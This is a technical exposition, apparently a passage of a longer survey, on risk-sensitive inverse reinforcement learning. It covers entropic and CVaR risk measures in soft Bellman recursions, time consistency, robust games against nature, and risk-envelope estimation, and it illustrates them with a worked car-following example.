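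This matters for software in current use. Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning, which estimates the likelihood gradient from sampled trajectories, uses the trajectory-level model and is well-founded only for deterministic dynamics. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the model's, can be derived from causal entropy, but many of its key results also require a deterministic environment. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) uses causal entropy to infer the rules an expert obeys, because the earlier version of the method used trajectory-level entropy and worked only for deterministic systems.

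Levine's remedy is to hold the disturbances at their true probabilities and look for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the risk-seeking distribution. If closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity to minimise is the average, over the policy's own trajectories, of

Σ log π(u_t | x_t) + C(τ) + constant

The disturbances' probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel. This leaves the expected cost minus the causal entropy, which is the objective of the risk-neutral model.

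### One recursion for every attitude to risk

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, asked what happens if closeness means something else. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, indexed by an order, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence at order 1. Using order 1 + η, they found that the expert minimises

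(1/η) log E[ exp( η Σ (c_t + log π(u_t | x_t)) ) ]

This is the entropic risk of a total that includes the costs and the log-probabilities of the actions taken. For small η, it is roughly the mean of that total plus η/2 times its variance, and as η goes to 0 it becomes the risk-neutral objective.

The solution changes only the top line of the soft recursion:

Q(x, u) = (1/η) log E[ exp( η (c(x, u, w) + V(x′)) ) ]

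The soft value and the policy follow from Q as before, and Ito and Kashima prove that this policy is the unique optimum for every η above −1 except 0. (They write the immediate cost outside the logarithm because it doesn't depend on the disturbance in their set-up.) The proof follows the one for the risk-neutral model, with the Rényi divergence of order 1 + η in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the same exponential choice rule gives the minimum for every η.

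As η falls towards −1, the policy converges to the trajectory-level model's policy. Ito and Kashima remark that nobody had previously known what objective that policy optimises when the dynamics are random. That policy is at the risk-seeking edge of their family, and the risk-neutral model is at η = 0.

| η | Score for staying close | Probability of staying close | Weight on braking |
|---|---|---|---|
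| −1 (trajectory-level) | 0.105 | 0.869 | 0.000005 |
| −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.794 | 0.039 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.602 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 5.51 | 0.029 | 0.943 |

The last column shows the probability of each outcome multiplied by exp(η × cost), rescaled so that the results sum to 1. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, call these probabilities the twisted dynamics. Their β corresponds to −η because they use rewards instead of costs. A driver with η = 0.1 behaves somewhat as if the leader braked nearly a quarter of the time.

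The trajectory-level model fixes η. If the observer allows for an inverse temperature β and weights trajectories by exp(−β × cost), the same derivation gives η = −β, so a more reliable expert is automatically more risk-seeking. As β grows, the score for staying close approaches its best-case cost of 0. It approaches the expected cost only as β shrinks toward 0, when the driver is choosing almost at random. The distortion is small only when the stakes are small compared with the noise in the expert's choices. With β = 1 and a braking cost of 1 instead of 10, staying close scores 0.065 against an expected cost of 0.1, a difference that would hardly matter.

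*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) presents a recursion with one parameter for how the agent chooses actions and another for how it treats randomness in the environment. Setting the second to zero gives the soft recursion with an ordinary expectation. Making the first infinite gives a perfect optimiser with entropic risk, and also taking the second to its risk-averse limit gives worst-case planning. The trajectory-level model uses a single parameter for both, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline for an expert whose reliability and attitude to risk are both unknown.

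### Why deterministic tasks cannot reveal risk aversion

If the next state is certain, the exponential and the logarithm in the top line cancel, so Q(x, u) = c(x, u) + V(x′) for any η. Ito and Kashima conclude that the ordinary maximum-entropy policy is optimal for every η above −1.

They stress that this is less obvious than it looks. The expert still chooses at random, so the total cost of a trip varies, and one might expect a risk-averse expert to dislike that. But the log-probabilities cancel this variation. At each stage c + log π equals V(x) − V(x′), and the value at the end is 0, so the sum over a whole trajectory is the soft value of the starting state. This sum is the same on every trajectory the expert might take, so its variance is zero and η has no effect.

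An observer with a deterministic model therefore gets the same likelihood for every η, so more recordings won't help estimate it. The same is true of any risk measure, such as CVaR, that leaves a cost unchanged when the cost is certain, if it replaces the expectation over disturbances in this recursion. For example, if some of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers avoided a road because its traffic was erratic, the 2008 model could only represent the road as costly.

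Granados and Pacheco trained risk-sensitive agents on CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. The task is deterministic, and their risk-sensitive value estimates were close to those of an ordinary method once they allowed for scale. To reveal attitudes to risk, they added random rewards with a mean of zero to part of a similar balancing task. The risk-seeking agent went to the noisy region and the risk-averse agent avoided it, though both earned high average returns. In a grid world where a fifth of moves went astray, their risk-averse agent took a long detour around a cliff, while the risk-seeking one walked beside it.

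The theorem also casts doubt on an experiment in Ito and Kashima's paper. They trained agents with several values of η to swing up a simulated pendulum, then lengthened the pendulum from 1 to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Costs rose less for agents with a larger η, and at η = 0.02 the distribution of costs barely changed. But the standard pendulum task has deterministic dynamics, so the exact optimal policy is the same for all the agents. The differences must have come from approximations in the training or from chance, and the comparison used only one trained policy for each η. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that risk aversion itself made the agents robust.

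A test needs random dynamics, but they aren't always enough. Suppose a driver at distance x from the lane centre makes one correction u, a gust adds Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the cost is half of u² plus half of the squared final distance. Ito and Kashima's formula for linear problems gives an average correction of −x/(2 − η). A risk-neutral driver corrects half the error on average, and one with η = 0.5 corrects two-thirds of it. But a risk-neutral driver whose cost puts twice as much weight on the squared final distance also corrects two-thirds, with the same spread around the average, so an observer who doesn't know the costs can't tell this driver from the risk-sensitive one.

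The deterministic result also depends on how the model charges for randomness. Ito and Kashima give a second risk-sensitive model, which replaces the log-probabilities with a Rényi entropy. The policy is still proportional to exp(−Q), but the soft value becomes

V(x) = −(1 / (1 − η)) log Σ exp(−(1 − η) Q(x, u))

In the earlier example of three routes of equal cost, two of which share their first road, the first model gives the shared road a probability of 2/3 for every η. The second gives it 2/3 at η = 0, 0.8 at η = 0.5 and 0.59 at η = −1. In the second model, η can affect behaviour even when there are no disturbances, but it then measures how much the driver values keeping two routes open, not the driver's attitude to traffic risk.

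### Does entropy make the expert cautious?

A common view is that maximum-entropy agents are robust, which could suggest that even the causal-entropy model has some caution built in. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) gave the first formal proof of this robustness in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They studied agents that learn from a known reward, but the modelled expert minimises the same objective.

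Their first theorem concerns errors in the reward, treated here as errors in the costs. After seeing the policy, an adversary may change the cost of each action, within a budget. Up to a constant, the policy's expected cost minus its entropy equals its expected cost under the worst change the budget allows. In the driver's case, log 2 is the smallest budget that also lets the adversary leave the costs unchanged. With that budget, the worst change adds 0.38 to the cost of staying close and subtracts 0.62 from the cost of hanging back, so that both cost 1.38. Mixing the two actions protects the driver against an attack on whichever one the driver uses most.

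This protects against errors in the estimated average cost of an action. It does not depend on the spread of outcomes around that average. If staying close always had a cost of exactly 1, with no chance of a collision, the driver's policy and the adversary's best attack would not change.

Eysenbach and Levine's second theorem covers changes in the dynamics, but only for an agent trained on a different, pessimistic reward. That reward takes the logarithm of the original and adds a term for the randomness of the next state. They note that earlier work on risk-averse agents often used the logarithm, so the modified reward already includes some caution. They state that maximum-entropy learning "is *not* robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on."

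Their experiments show a different kind of benefit. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to insert a peg in a hole, and the researchers then moved the hole to the worst place they could find within a given distance. At shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the goal, while the standard agent had learned only one. Having alternatives helps when the task changes after training, but it doesn't make an agent avoid a gamble whose odds it already knows. The benefit also appeared only when the weight on entropy was fairly large.

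Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that entropy can greatly worsen CVaR, a risk-averse score. For any weight on entropy and any CVaR level strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which the entropy-seeking agent's CVaR is worse than the ordinary optimal agent's by any chosen margin. In it, one action leads to a sure result and the other to a gamble that is very slightly worse on average, so the ordinary agent always takes the sure result while the entropy-seeking agent takes the gamble about half the time.

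A small change to the driver's costs reproduces this. If hanging back costs 0.9, just under the expected cost of 1 for staying close, a perfect risk-neutral optimiser always hangs back, and its CVaR at level 0.2 is 0.9. The causal-entropy driver stays close with probability 0.475 and has a CVaR of 3.06. If braking instead costs 1,000 and uneventful following saves 110, the expected cost of staying close is still 1. The causal-entropy driver's choices don't change, but its CVaR rises to 238, while the optimiser's stays at 0.9.

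The theorem proves that this effect can occur, but not that it usually does. With the original costs, the effect runs slightly the other way. A perfect risk-neutral optimiser always stays close and has a CVaR of 5, while the causal-entropy driver sometimes hangs back and has a CVaR of 4.92. Entropy shifts probability towards the action that is worse on average, which here is the safe one. An observer therefore can't take hanging back a quarter of the time as a sign of caution, since a risk-neutral driver with noisy choices does the same.

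Ashlag and colleagues also show why adjusting the entropy term can't fix this. Suppose we want a penalty that depends only on the policy and the true probabilities, and that raises the expected cost to its worst case over a set of possible disturbance probabilities. If every outcome has the same cost, changing the probabilities doesn't change the expected cost, so the penalty must be zero. But the penalty doesn't depend on the costs, so it must be zero for all other costs too. A penalty that protects against unfavourable probabilities therefore has to depend on which outcomes have high costs, and a policy's entropy doesn't.

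## What changes in the soft-value recursion when a risk measure replaces the expectation?

The risk-sensitive model changes one line of the risk-neutral recursion. In both models the soft value and the policy are

V(x) = softmin over u of Q(x, u)

π(u | x) = exp(V(x) − Q(x, u))

and the models differ only in how the expert scores an action:

risk-neutral: Q(x, u) = E[ c(x, u, w) + V(x′) ]

risk-sensitive: Q(x, u) = ρ( c(x, u, w) + V(x′) )

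Singh and colleagues use the second form, with a coherent ρ, in their model of drivers. If ρ is the expectation, the second form reduces to the first, so the benchmark is a special case of the risk-sensitive model. If ρ is entropic risk, the second form becomes Ito and Kashima's recursion.

Replacing the expectation with ρ has a larger effect than it appears to, because the recursion applies ρ at each stage to a quantity that already contains the ρ of every later stage. An expert who applies CVaR at 0.2 at each stage is usually not minimising the CVaR of the whole drive's cost, and may be far more cautious than one who is.

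### Scoring risk one stage at a time

The ρ in the recursion is a conditional risk measure, which maps the random costs after stage t to one number for each possible history up to t. Singh and colleagues call it coherent if it satisfies the four axioms after every history. Any cost the driver already knows at stage t counts as a constant, so translation invariance lets us take it outside ρ. In their model the driver first prepares for the leader's next manoeuvre and then reacts to it. The costs of preparing stay outside ρ because the manoeuvre can't change them.

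For costs Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂ at successive stages, the recursion nests the scores:

Z₀ + ρ( Z₁ + ρ( Z₂ ) )

Nesting expectations makes no difference, because the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. Rosas and colleagues note that entropic risk has the same property, but that measures that reweight outcomes by rank, such as CVaR, generally don't.

The argument for nesting is time consistency. As Tamar and colleagues define it, an outcome that will look less risky in every state of the world at the next stage should also look less risky now. The CVaR of the total cost can break this rule. Suppose the leader brakes with probability 0.1, and the driver must then either brake too, at a certain cost of 8, or swerve, which costs 4 nine times out of ten and 24 otherwise. If the leader carries on, the drive costs nothing. A driver who applies CVaR at 0.2 to the total cost compares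 two plans before setting out:

plan to brake: (0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 4

plan to swerve: (0.01 × 24 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 3

The driver plans to swerve if the leader brakes. But once the leader has braked, the same measure gives swerving a score of (0.1 × 24 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.2 = 14, against 8 for braking, so the driver brakes, even though the driver had planned for this situation. Before the drive, the worst fifth of outcomes includes every case in which the leader brakes, so the driver compares the two responses by their average costs, 6 and 8. Afterwards, the worst fifth includes only the worst results of swerving.

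*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls this the fixed approach to CVaR, because the driver reapplies the same α at each stage. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), practitioners commonly apply a risk measure to the remaining costs in this way, and critics regard the resulting reversals as typical of irrational behaviour.

One way to avoid the reversal is to stick to the original plan, which amounts to changing α along the way. In the example, α has to rise from 0.2 to 1 if the leader brakes and fall to 0.11 if the leader carries on. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes this precommitted version, in which α depends on the states and outcomes so far. The best policy may then depend on more than the current state, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out, and planning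 algorithms have to add information to the state. This is awkward for an observer because the same driver may behave differently in two recordings of the same traffic situation if the earlier part of the drive went differently.

Nesting keeps α fixed and makes the driver plan with the scores that will apply later. In the example, a driver with nested CVaR expects to brake, so the state after the leader brakes has a value of 8 and the whole drive scores 0.5 × 8 = 4. The driver's plan therefore matches the later choice. Singh and colleagues, following Andrzej Ruszczyński, say that dynamic risk scores must have this nested form to be monotone and rational over time.

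This argument doesn't require the expert to use the same ρ everywhere. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that, under an assumption, choosing suitable risk measures for each state and stage makes a given policy, such as one optimal for the total cost, consistent with a nested problem. The restriction in the recursion above therefore comes from both nesting and using one fixed ρ.

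### Nested CVaR is much more cautious than CVaR of the total

Suppose the driver in the last example can only swerve. The CVaR of the total cost is still 3. Nested CVaR first scores the swerve at 14, then the drive at 0.5 × 14 = 7. The outcome that costs 24 has a true probability of 0.01. CVaR of the total cost raises its weight to 0.05, while nested CVaR raises it to 0.25 because it can multiply a probability by five at each of the two stages.

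*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* has an example with four equally likely end states. The two worst cost 2 and 4, so the CVaR of the total cost at level 0.5 is 3. If two successive even forks lead to the four end states, nested CVaR, which is applied at each fork, is 4. The worst half of the outcomes at each fork is the worse branch, so nested CVaR equals the cost of the worst path.

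The gap between nested CVaR and the CVaR of the total cost grows with the number of stages. Suppose a driver follows the leader along ten stretches of road, and on each one the leader brakes independently with probability 0.1, at a cost of 10. The expected total is 10 and its CVaR at 0.1 is 28.5. Nested CVaR at 0.1 is 100, the cost if the leader brakes on every stretch, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives a similar example, in which an agent using nested CVaR at 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

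A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without the length of a stage. With α = 0.1, the score is 28.5 if all ten stretches are treated as one stage and 100 if they are treated as ten. Singh and colleagues assume that a new disturbance arrives every N time steps and apply ρ to the cost accumulated in between, so N is part of their account of how cautious a driver is. Entropic risk avoids this problem when later costs aren't discounted, because the nested score equals the score of the total cost.

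In *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) write that nested risk and risk on the total return are not directly comparable, and that either may be preferable depending on the application. For inferring an expert's costs, the nested form has the practical advantage of fitting the soft recursion without enlarging the state, though this is not evidence that people evaluate risk this way.

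### A two-stage drive

The examples so far had a driver who optimises perfectly. Now suppose the driver chooses at random with β = 1. Hanging back costs 2 and ends the problem. Staying close costs nothing now, and nothing later if the leader carries on. With probability 0.1 the leader brakes, and the driver then has two possible responses, each with a cost of 8. The soft value after braking is

V = −log( exp(−8) + exp(−8) ) = 8 − log 2 = 7.307

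The risk-neutral driver scores staying close at 0.1 × 7.307 = 0.73 and chooses it with probability

exp(−0.73) / ( exp(−0.73) + exp(−2) ) = 0.781

Under CVaR at 0.2 the braking outcome gets a weight of 0.5, so staying close scores 3.65 and its probability is only 0.161.

Part of this result comes from the log 2 in the soft value rather than from the cost of a near miss. The log 2 is an entropy credit that the driver receives for having two equally good responses after a near miss. The credit lowers the score for staying close by 0.07 in the risk-neutral model and by 0.35 under CVaR, because ρ multiplies the weight on both the credit and the cost by five.

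The effect can be large. If the driver had 100 responses after braking, each still with a cost of 8, the soft value there would be 8 − log 100 = 3.39. The risk-neutral probability of staying close would rise from 0.781 to 0.840, but the CVaR probability would rise from 0.161 to 0.575. The CVaR driver would go from usually hanging back to usually staying close, even though each response has the same cost as before.

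Some of these credits cancel. If every first action leads to a later state, and the observer splits every later action into two identical copies, then all the soft values fall by log 2. Translation invariance takes this constant out of ρ, so the first choice doesn't change. The distortion comes from outcomes that leave different numbers of good options. Singh and colleagues reduce it by giving the driver the same finite list of control sequences at every stage. The observer can obtain this list by grouping the recorded sequences. But the credit also depends on how many sequences have costs close to the minimum, which still varies from state to state.

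Their recursion also uses the softmin with an inverse temperature of 1 at every future stage, so β affects only the probability of the driver's current action. At β = 1 this is the same as using β at every stage. At β = 0.5 their version describes a driver who is unreliable now but expects to be more reliable later. It gives a 0.304 probability of staying close under CVaR, while using β throughout would give a soft value of 8 − 2 log 2 after braking and a 0.342 probability of staying close.

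### Why not leave the entropy credit out?

A simple way to remove the credit is to replace the softmin with the Boltzmann-weighted average Σ π(u | x) Q(x, u), which is the average score of the driver's actions with no deduction for entropy. In the braking state, this average is 8 however many equal responses there are.

| Value of the braking state | Staying close, expectation | Staying close, CVaR at 0.2 |
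|---|---|---|
| Softmin, two responses: 7.31 | 0.781 | 0.161 |
| Softmin, 100 responses: 3.39 | 0.840 | 0.575 |
| Boltzmann-weighted average: 8 | 0.769 | 0.119 |

Unlike the softmin, the weighted average can make a state look better when one of its actions gets worse. Suppose two actions have scores of 0 and 2, where lower is better, so that their weighted average is 0.24. If the second action's score rises to 3, the driver chooses it less often and the average falls to 0.14. This violates monotonicity, which time consistency depends on.

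The other fault of the weighted average is that it can magnify changes in the scores. If the better action's score rises from 0 to 0.5, the average rises by 0.54. With the softmin, the value never changes by more than the largest change in the scores. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) describes a 1996 counterexample by Littman in which repeated planning updates with the weighted average can drive two value functions apart, but argues that the operator can still be useful in practice.

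*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes mellowmax, which takes the logarithm of the average of the exponentials instead of their sum, and suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a natural use for it. In terms of costs, mellowmax equals the softmin plus log n, where n is the number of actions. It gives the braking state a value of 8 and has neither of the two faults, but a useless option makes the state look worse. If the two responses cost 8 and 100, the softmin gives 8.00 and mellowmax gives 8.69. Rosas and colleagues' version of the soft recursion explains this, since it penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. With a uniform reference policy, the driver is penalized for never using the bad response.

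The observer has to decide how much an extra option is worth to the expert, and a risk measure can multiply the effect of that decision. The standard softmin has the advantage of coming from the same optimisation problem as the Boltzmann policy.

### The expert's own randomness stays outside the risk measure

The optimisation problem becomes clear if we write down the value of an arbitrary policy:

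V^π(x) = Σ π(u | x) [ ρ( c(x, u, w) + V^π(x′) ) + log π(u | x) ]

The sum averages over the driver's own choices, while ρ acts only on the disturbances. At the last stage, the identity that gave the risk-neutral policy again gives the softmin as the minimum, now with ρ(c) as the cost of each action. One stage earlier, by monotonicity, a lower value at a later state can't raise the score of any action that leads there. The driver should therefore make every later value as low as possible, and the same identity gives the softmin at that stage.

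Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, define risk in the same way, without the entropy term. Tamar and colleagues use a different definition, in which the policy's randomness and the environment's are mixed before ρ scores the result. For a perfect optimiser who never randomises, the definitions agree. For a noisy driver they don't. Take the single decision with costs of 0, 10 and 2, CVaR at 0.2, and a driver who stays close half the time. Scoring each action separately gives (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. If we mix them first, braking behind a close follower happens on 5% of drives and hanging back on 50%, so the worst fifth averages

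(0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 2) / 0.2 = 4

With the entropy term included, the best probability of staying close is 0.047 under the first definition and 0.018 under the second. The second definition doesn't generally give a Boltzmann policy with a fixed score for each action, because the effect of choosing one action depends on how often the driver chooses the others.

Mixing can also give the expert a reason to randomise on purpose. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) showed that a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one when the objective uses risk measures. Zhang and colleagues add that this can't happen with measures, such as CVaR, that never rate a mixture better than its best component. With other measures, an observer couldn't tell deliberate randomisation from mistakes. If ρ acts only on the disturbances,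 randomising never has this advantage, so all of the randomness comes from the entropy term and β still measures reliability.

This is less clearly true of people. In the economists' account, the driver knows today's hidden benefits when choosing, so they involve no risk. Tomorrow's are still unknown, and the soft value takes an ordinary average over them. The model therefore describes someone who dislikes uncertainty about the leader but is neutral about the chance of being dazzled or distracted at the next stage. It doesn't fit a driver who slows down because of possible distractions.

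### A game against nature

When ρ is coherent, the risk envelope turns the top line of the recursion into

Q(x, u) = maximum over q in the envelope of E_q[ c(x, u, w) + V(x′) ]

We can read this as a game between the expert and nature, an imaginary opponent who sees the state and the action and then chooses the least favourable distribution that the envelope allows. For CVaR, nature ranks the outcomes by c + V(x′) and, starting with the worst, multiplies each probability by 1/α until the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-stage drive, nature raises the probability of braking from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the uneventful outcome.

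Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, analysed this game because experts may be unsure of the dynamics and act conservatively. They argue that an observer who ignores this caution will infer inaccurate rewards. Their main theorem assumes that nature's choice for one state and action places no limit on its choices for any others. The best policy is then a Boltzmann policy with worst-case scores, and the value is the same even if nature has to announce all its distributions before the expert chooses a policy.

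Once nature has announced the probabilities, the expert faces an ordinary maximum-entropy problem. In the two-stage example, the leader in that problem brakes half the time. Nature chooses this 0.5 based on the costs, so it isn't a fixed belief about the leader. If an uneventful drive cost more than a near miss, nature would set the probability of braking to 0.

The assumption that nature moves after the expert matters when different actions are vulnerable to different events. Suppose the leader will drift left or right with equal probability, and the driver must pick a side. The penalty is 10 if the driver picks the side the leader drifts to and zero otherwise. Under CVaR at 0.5, nature can make either drift certain. If nature chooses after seeing the driver's action, both sides have a penalty of 10 and the soft value is 9.31. If it must choose one distribution for both actions, its worst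 choice for the driver is to leave the probabilities at one half, so both sides have an expected penalty of 5 and the soft value is 4.31. The driver picks each side half the time in both cases, so behaviour at this point doesn't reveal which game applies. The difference affects only how hard the driver tries to avoid reaching this situation.

Mai and Jaillet also solve the version in which nature chooses one distribution per state. The policy is still Boltzmann if the set of distributions is convex and compact, but nature's problem involves all the actions at once and is harder to solve. In the recursion that Singh and colleagues use, nature chooses a distribution separately for each action. This fits Ellsberg's bettors, who appear to judge a bet on red and a bet on black by different mixtures of the same urn.

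Zhang and colleagues extend the game to convex risk measures. Nature may then choose any distribution but incurs a penalty for moving away from the true one. For entropic risk, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by η.

### What still works

For a drive with a fixed number of stages, the observer can still compute the values backwards from the end, and the policy still depends only on the current state and stage. If the problem has no fixed end, one usually multiplies V(x′) by a discount factor γ below 1 and repeats the recursion until the values settle. This also works for the risk-sensitive model. Suppose two guesses at the value function differ by at most d at every state. By monotonicity and translation invariance, the scores they produce differ by at most γd. The softmin has the same two properties, so the new values also differ by at most γd. Each repetition therefore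 multiplies the error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 repetitions reduce it to less than 1% of its original size.

The argument uses only two of the four axioms, so it also covers entropic risk. Mai and Jaillet prove the result for the robust game and find that the computation takes only modestly longer than in the risk-neutral case. Zhang and colleagues prove that following the exact gradient of their risk-sensitive objective leads to a globally optimal policy in problems with finitely many states and actions, but this can fail when ρ is also applied to the policy's own randomness.

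These results assume that the disturbances' probabilities are known. Learning them from data is harder, because ρ can put most of its weight on events that rarely occur in the recordings. For nested entropic risk, Bahrami and colleagues showed that the number of recorded transitions needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows exponentially with |η|/(1 − γ) in the worst case. The risk-neutral problem has no such exponential term.

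### What the risk measure takes away

In the risk-neutral model, feature matching works because the expected cost is linear in how often the expert visits each state and action. A risk measure generally removes this linearity. Suppose staying close has two features, one equal to 1 when the leader brakes and the other when the leader carries on. With a weight of 10 on each, the cost is always 10, so its CVaR at 0.2 is 10. Scored separately, the two weighted features have CVaRs of 5 and 10, which sum to 15, so the observer can't score the features one at a time and add the results.

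Fitting the weights by feature matching fails for the same reason. Say an observer keeps the min-max loss, which is the cost incurred minus the soft value of the starting state, but uses the risk-sensitive soft value. A driver uses CVaR at 0.2, the costs are (0, 10, 2), and the observer knows everything except the braking cost. The driver stays close on 4.7% of drives, and the leader brakes on a tenth of those. Minimising the loss matches the observed frequency of drives with both events to their frequency under CVaR's distorted probabilities, where the leader brakes half the time. The fitted model therefore stays close only a fifth as often as the driver does, and the estimated braking cost is 13.3 instead of 10, an error that more recordings wouldn't correct.

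Maximum likelihood avoids this error and would recover the 10, because it compares the model with the driver's choices, not the leader's. But the likelihood no longer follows from maximising entropy subject to matched averages, which was its original justification. Ziebart and colleagues' guarantee about worst-case log-loss relied on the same constraints, so it doesn't carry over either. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the gap and adopt the exponential rule as an assumption, on the grounds that it has worked well in practice with noisy demonstrations even where the original argument didn't apply.

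The risk-neutral soft value is also a concave function of the cost weights, which makes the min-max loss convex. A coherent risk measure is a maximum of expectations, so it is convex, and combining it with the softmin gives a function that is in general neither concave nor convex. An observer who follows the gradient may therefore stop at weights that are only locally optimal.

Many coherent measures, including CVaR, also introduce kinks. Suppose the cost is b if the leader brakes and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is 0.1b for every b, but CVaR at 0.2 is 0.5b when b is positive and 0 when b is negative, so its slope jumps from 0 to 0.5 where the two outcomes tie. The same happens wherever a change in the weights alters the ranking of the outcomes that determine CVaR. At such points the gradient isn't unique, and the usual formulas for standard errors don't apply because they assume a smooth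 likelihood. Entropic risk has no kinks, which is one practical reason to use it even though it isn't coherent.

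## How are costs and risk attitudes estimated together?

An observer who knows neither the driver's costs nor risk measure has to estimate both from the same choices. This is difficult because the two are multiplied together in the score of a gamble, which under a coherent risk measure is a sum of costs, each multiplied by its probability in the worst case. The earliest method for coherent measures starts with known costs and finds the risk envelope by ruling out probabilities inconsistent with the driver's choices.

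### Cutting down the risk envelope

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues) develops this method for a single decision with a continuous control. Suppose the driver chooses a gap of u metres between 0 and 10. The cost is u² if the leader carries on and (10 − u)² if the leader brakes. If the leader brakes with probability q, the expected cost is lowest at u = 10q, so a risk-neutral driver leaves 1 metre when q = 0.1. A driver who uses CVaR at 0.25 allows for a braking probability of up to 0.4 and leaves 4 metres.

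The observer sees the 4 metres and asks which braking probability would make that gap the best one. The answer is 0.4, and the expected cost is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24. The envelope can't contain any probability v that gives a higher expected cost at this gap, so

16(1 − v) + 36v ≤ 24

which means v ≤ 0.4. If the envelope also contained 0.5, the worst case at 4 metres would be 26, and the driver could have lowered it by leaving a wider gap.

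With more than two disturbances, many distributions can make the observed action optimal. Write g(x, u) for the list of costs, one for each disturbance. The observer solves

τ′ = maximum of g(x, u) · v

over all probability distributions v for which the derivative of g(x, u) · v with respect to u is zero. (If the control is at one of its limits, the derivative only needs to have the right sign.) This is a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. The envelope must then lie in the half-space g(x, u) · v ≤ τ′.

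The proof follows the example. At the driver's optimum, some mixture of the envelope's worst-case distributions makes the derivative zero, and the expected cost under that mixture is the driver's risk score. The mixture is one of the candidates in the linear program, so τ′ is at least as high as the risk score. No distribution in the envelope has an expected cost above the risk score, so none has one above τ′.

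The algorithm starts with all possible distributions and makes one cut per demonstration. Each new linear program searches only the remaining distributions, which makes later cuts tighter. If the costs are right and the driver optimises perfectly, the true envelope always lies inside the remaining set.

Singh and colleagues proved that the predictions converge under restrictive conditions. The demonstrations must come arbitrarily close to every state in a region. The costs must vary continuously with the state, be strictly convex in the control, and not stay low for arbitrarily large controls. Under these conditions, the remaining set predicts the expert's action correctly everywhere in the region. Whether the predictions converge for non-convex costs is an open question.

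The theorem doesn't guarantee that the set shrinks to the true envelope. In the example, a driver whose envelope runs from 0 to 0.4 leaves 4 metres, and so does a driver whose envelope contains only 0.4, so we can't determine which envelope a driver has from more recordings of the same choice.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances. They used quadratic costs and generated the dynamics and the true envelope at random. After about 20 demonstrations, the remaining set was close to the true envelope. In the later paper, Singh and colleagues reported that the error in predicting 30 new actions had already fallen sharply after 10 demonstrations.

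These experts never made mistakes, and the method does not allow for any. If the driver once leaves a 3-metre gap through inattention, the observer cuts the envelope at 0.3 and permanently excludes the true value of 0.4. When the driver next leaves a 4-metre gap, a linear program restricted to the remaining set has no solution. Even without that restriction, the smallest of these gaps would determine the estimate. The half-space method therefore has the same weakness as the perfect-optimiser models that the Boltzmann policy replaced.

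### Adding unknown costs

To handle unknown costs, Majumdar and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Fixing the sum doesn't limit the behaviour the model can explain if the expert is a perfect optimiser with a coherent risk measure, because rescaling all the costs doesn't change the best action. But the linear program now contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown weights, so it is no longer linear.

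They replace each product with a single new variable. Suppose the worst-case probability of braking is 0.4, and the weights are 0.8 on danger and 0.2 on lost time. The products form a table:

| | Danger | Lost time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Leader carries on | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The problem is linear in this table's entries, so the observer can make cuts in the space of tables as before. The remaining tables are enough to predict actions. The observer can also recover the probabilities from the row sums and the weights from the column sums.

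However, the linear program also allows tables that aren't products. For example, the rows could be (0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.2), which have the same sums. This table describes a driver who cares about lost time only when the leader carries on, and no single pair of weights fits this table. A constraint that excludes such tables would make the problem non-convex.

Singh and colleagues suggest checking that the weights recovered from different corners of the remaining set are close together, and that each corner is close to a true table of products. In a simulated test with three cost features and 200 demonstrations, the recovered weights clustered near the true ones.

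### Why longer drives need a different method

The half-space method needs the cost of the driver's action under every disturbance, including those that didn't happen. On a real drive, that cost depends on how the driver would have reacted to each disturbance. If the leader can do four things, each recording shows the driver's reaction to only one of them.

When the driver plans for only one disturbance, the observer can first infer the three missing reactions and then make the cut, which was the 2017 approach. When the driver looks further ahead, each missing reaction starts another plan with its own unseen branches. The optimality conditions are then non-linear in the unseen plans, and Singh and colleagues judged the resulting problem intractable.

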